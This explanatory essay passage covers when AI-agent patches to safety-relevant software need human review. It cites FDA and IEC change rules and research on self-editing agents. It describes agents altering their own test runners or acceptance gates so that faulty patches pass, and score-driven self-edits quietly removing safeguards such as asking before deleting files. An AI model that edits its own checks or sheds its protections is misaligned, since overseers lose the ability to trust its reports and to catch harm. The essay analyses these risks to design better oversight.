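For the fever alarm, review remains worthwhile until the chance of a regression falls below 0.03%, or about one patch in 3,300. The agent would have to become nearly 70 times as reliable to reach that point, so the conclusion hardly depends on the exact numbers.

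For the server, releasing the patch now is better only if the review would take more than 0.6 days, or about 14 hours. If an expert can check the patch in half a day, it is worth waiting even during an attack.

An attack doesn't always justify an immediate release. If the same flaw were in a pump that delivers drugs to patients, a regression might do $20 million of harm. An immediate release would then add $2.4 million of expected harm, eight times the harm it avoided. A hospital could instead disconnect the pumps from the network to reduce *h* while people review the patch.

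An operator can also install the patch on a few servers first instead of everywhere at once, which limits the harm from a regression, and have someone review it while it runs. This helps less when the harm is irreversible. Operators should also keep their other defences in place, because the patch may not have fixed the vulnerability. The formula leaves out the extra harm if they relax those defences too soon.

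The most important inputs are also the hardest to estimate. For coupled faults, *r* can be anywhere from near zero to near one, and the agent usually has no reliable estimate of it. A manufacturer that can't estimate *r* or *H* for a protective function can still calculate how small they would have to be to justify release without review.

### Rules for changing safety-relevant software

The FDA's 2002 guidance warns that "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact". After any change, a manufacturer should analyse the effect on the whole system and rerun enough old tests to show that vulnerable parts still work. For a repair to the fever alarm's reading, this would mean testing the whole alarm as well as the display.

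The guidance ties the amount of checking to the software's complexity and safety risk, regardless of company size. It calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and recommends independent evaluation, especially for higher-risk software. The reviewer can be an outside firm or an employee who did not work on the design. The guidance is not legally binding, and manufacturers can meet the underlying regulations in other ways. Most of it is still in use, since a later FDA guidance on production software replaces only part of it.

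IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, also requires manufacturers to check whether each change could create a new hazard or interfere with an existing protection. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems in general, requires them to analyse how a proposed change would affect safety and to repeat any development steps the change affects.

Regulators can also approve some changes before anyone makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that contain AI. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change in it.

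Such a plan could cover retraining a model that reads scans and set a minimum accuracy for every new version. It fits an agent's repairs less well, because nobody can describe the repair of an undiscovered fault in advance. The manufacturer must still validate every change by the agreed method, so the plan doesn't allow unreviewed patching.

Under the 2002 guidance, manufacturers should also use testing tools that are at least as good as the device software they test, and keep evidence of having validated those tools. An agent that writes and runs tests seems to count as such a tool. It is much harder to validate if it keeps changing itself.

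### Agents that edit themselves

Agents that improve themselves usually leave the underlying language model alone and edit the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and checks around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) warns that an unchanged model does not show that such a system is stable, because the harness can still change.

A harness can contain coupled faults like any other program. *SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) examines 930 developer-reported bugs in agents based on language models. Only 5% to 7% of the fixes changed a prompt. It describes an agent's planning, memory and tools as tightly coupled, so an error in one can spread to the others.

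An agent that edits its own code may also change the check used to accept or reject its patch. Suppose an agent maintains its own test runner, and some tests occasionally hang. The agent changes the runner to stop any test after 60 seconds, but the new code mistakenly records hung tests as passes. If the acceptance check uses the new runner, the results look at least as good as before, and the change is accepted.

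The fault then affects every program the agent repairs, because if a patch makes a program hang, the test that should catch the hang now passes. When someone corrects the runner, many tests may fail at once, and a gate that forbids new failures will reject the correction. Rolling the runner back doesn't remove the bad patches it already let through. To find them, the agent's owner needs a record of which version of the agent wrote and checked each patch.

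*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in simulated or physical environments, calls a self-edit recursive if it changes the parts that produce or accept later edits, such as the verifiers. It notes that many systems have weak gates for accepting edits, such as a check that the new code compiles. Live-SWE-agent leaves even less opportunity to check edits because, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it edits its own tools while working on a task.

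### How much damage self-edits do

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known self-editing agents. The system starts with a simple coding agent and keeps an archive of versions. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a version from the archive and is more likely to pick one with a higher score. That version then edits its own code, usually in response to a task it failed. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The best version solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20% for the original.

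During that rise, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, according to an analysis of the public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026). The system tested each version only once, so chance accounts for part of both numbers. On average, an edit raised the score by just 1.1 percentage points.

The edits were also no better at repairing the failures that prompted them than at repairing others. Across 145 edits from six runs of the system and its variants, the new version solved the task that prompted the edit in 8.3% of cases, compared with 11.6% for the other tasks its parent had failed. In a simulation where edits did as much harm as good on average, the best score still reached about 51%, because the system kept building on the lucky ones. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole improvement, although the simulation doesn't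 rule out other causes.

This is an acceptable way to find a good design for a coding agent, but a poor way to maintain one that people rely on. If edits are judged only by score, an edit that repairs seven behaviours and breaks six others is a success, even if one of the six was a safeguard.

Self-editing did produce working agents more often than a fixed editor. When the agent edited itself, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent. When the original agent edited all the later versions, only 33% did, and the share fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. The original agent seems to have become less suited to editing the later versions as their code diverged from its own.

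The evidence on whether damage builds up is less clear. In one variant without an archive, each edit started from the latest working version, and the best score in 80 rounds was only 23.3%. *Darwin Gödel Machine* attributes this to a bad edit making later improvement harder. But this variant also had no way to favour better versions, and in He's simulation that alone produced almost the same result.

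An archive also helps with coupled faults because it can keep changes that lower the score at first. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A gate that required each edit to improve the score would have rejected them, just as it would reject half of a coupled repair.

#### When a model rewrites its own instructions

The paper by He also describes experiments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions after seeing one of its mistakes. With the original three-line instructions, the model answered 79.4% of 180 questions correctly. The average revision repaired about 10 of the 37 wrong answers and broke about 44 of the 143 correct ones, so accuracy fell by 19 points.

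More than half of the newly wrong answers had a problem with their form, such as a missing final answer or reasoning that ran past the length limit. Revisions that rewrote the rule on length and format lost far more than those that kept it. More generous scoring removed about half of the total loss.

In a second study, the software around the model supplied that rule, and the model could not edit it. Accuracy on new questions then fell by no more than one point on average. The two studies differed in other ways, but the result supports keeping essential rules out of the editable part of an agent.

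Another experiment shows how a faulty rule can survive the repair meant to remove it. The researcher added a rule telling the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In each of 12 attempts, the model saw one of these failures and revised its instructions, but no revision fixed the problem. In six, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. Two revisions made the rule stricter. These counts are rough because an AI assistant classified the diagnoses. A larger model might well have noticed that the rule was wrong, but the difficulty is general to self-repair, because the agent starts by assuming that its own rules are right.

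### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

The usual safeguard is to prevent the agent from editing the checks that its patches must pass. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can change its own prompts, tools and notes, but not the scorers, hidden tests, budget or rules. An edit may change at most 12 files. It must not raise the running cost above 1.5 times that of the current version, or lower the score on either of two sets of tasks by more than 0.03. An edit that raises the score by more than 0.3 must wait for a person to review it, presumably because such a large jump may mean that the test is broken.

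These limits could still allow a slow decline. If the gate compares each edit only with the latest accepted version, ten edits that each lower the score by 0.03 could together lower it by 0.3, and five edits that each raise the cost by 50% could make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. Also comparing each new version with a fixed early one would prevent both.

The gate has also had little testing. The one time the agent tried to adopt notes it had written for itself, the gate rejected them because of their cost. Elsewhere in the project, agents wrote the scoring programs for three research tasks, and other agents checked them. In one run, the score pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught it.

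*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design more thoroughly. An agent studies its failures on one set of tasks and proposes small edits to its harness. The gate runs each edit on those tasks and on a second set that the agent never sees. It accepts an edit if the number of solved tasks rises in at least one set and falls in neither. The final harness beat the original in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, MiniMax M2.5 solved 52.5% of the tasks, up from 46.0%.

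Like other rules based on totals, this one can accept an edit that breaks some tasks if it repairs more. The scores on the second set are also somewhat inflated, because the gate used that set to choose the edits. An independent estimate would need a third set of tasks not used in the selection.

Coupling causes another problem when several edits pass in the same round. The system merges them, and the published procedure has no step that compares the merged version with the old one before adopting it. Suppose one edit makes the agent create its output file early, and another makes it stop sooner when it seems stuck. Each might help alone, but together they could leave a half-finished file that looks complete. Nothing in the final results suggests that this happened, but a gate for safety-relevant edits should test the combination.

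An agent that keeps proposing edits will also get some past the gate by luck. If a gate accepts 5% of useless edits, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 such edits is 64%. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a night when the agent's own small tests showed an improvement that a further run on 256 reserved tasks did not confirm. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a statistical gate that limits this risk over any number of edits. The gate also has to correct for how an edit, once in use, changes the conditions in which the system judges it.

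Even the more ambitious systems don't let the agent change how its work is judged. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its own self-improvement procedure, but in their main experiments it could not change the evaluation or how the system chose which versions to build on. Those experiments therefore didn't test what happens when an agent can edit its own gate.

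#### Protections that no test covers

A gate prevents regressions only in the behaviour it measures. If an agent removed its habit of asking before it deletes files, a coding benchmark wouldn't detect the change, and the score might even rise because the agent would finish sooner. *Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-editing could worsen unsafe behaviour with each generation. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

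Some protections erode without anyone intending it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on their own output became less safe even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful. Agents can also pick up unsafe tools, so the paper recommends scanning a new tool for vulnerabilities before adding it, then having a model check it again when the agent reuses it for something else.

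When the researchers told agents to assess whether an outside project was safe before turning it into a tool, the refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still accepted about three in ten projects, too many for the instruction to be a reliable safety check.

A more reliable approach is to give each protection its own pass-to-pass test and require every test to keep passing, no matter how much the overall score improves. Such a test might put the agent in a copy of a real project and check that it asks before deleting data. *Self-Harness* acknowledges that higher-stakes edits need stronger gates than a count of solved tasks.

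A manufacturer can also keep self-improvement separate from safety-relevant work. The agent can experiment on copies of itself, while one fixed, validated version patches the device software. A new version replaces it only after passing the same validation, with tests and reviewers that the agent did not choose. This slows improvement, but every patch comes from a known version of the agent, so if someone later finds a fault in that version, the manufacturer knows which patches to check again.
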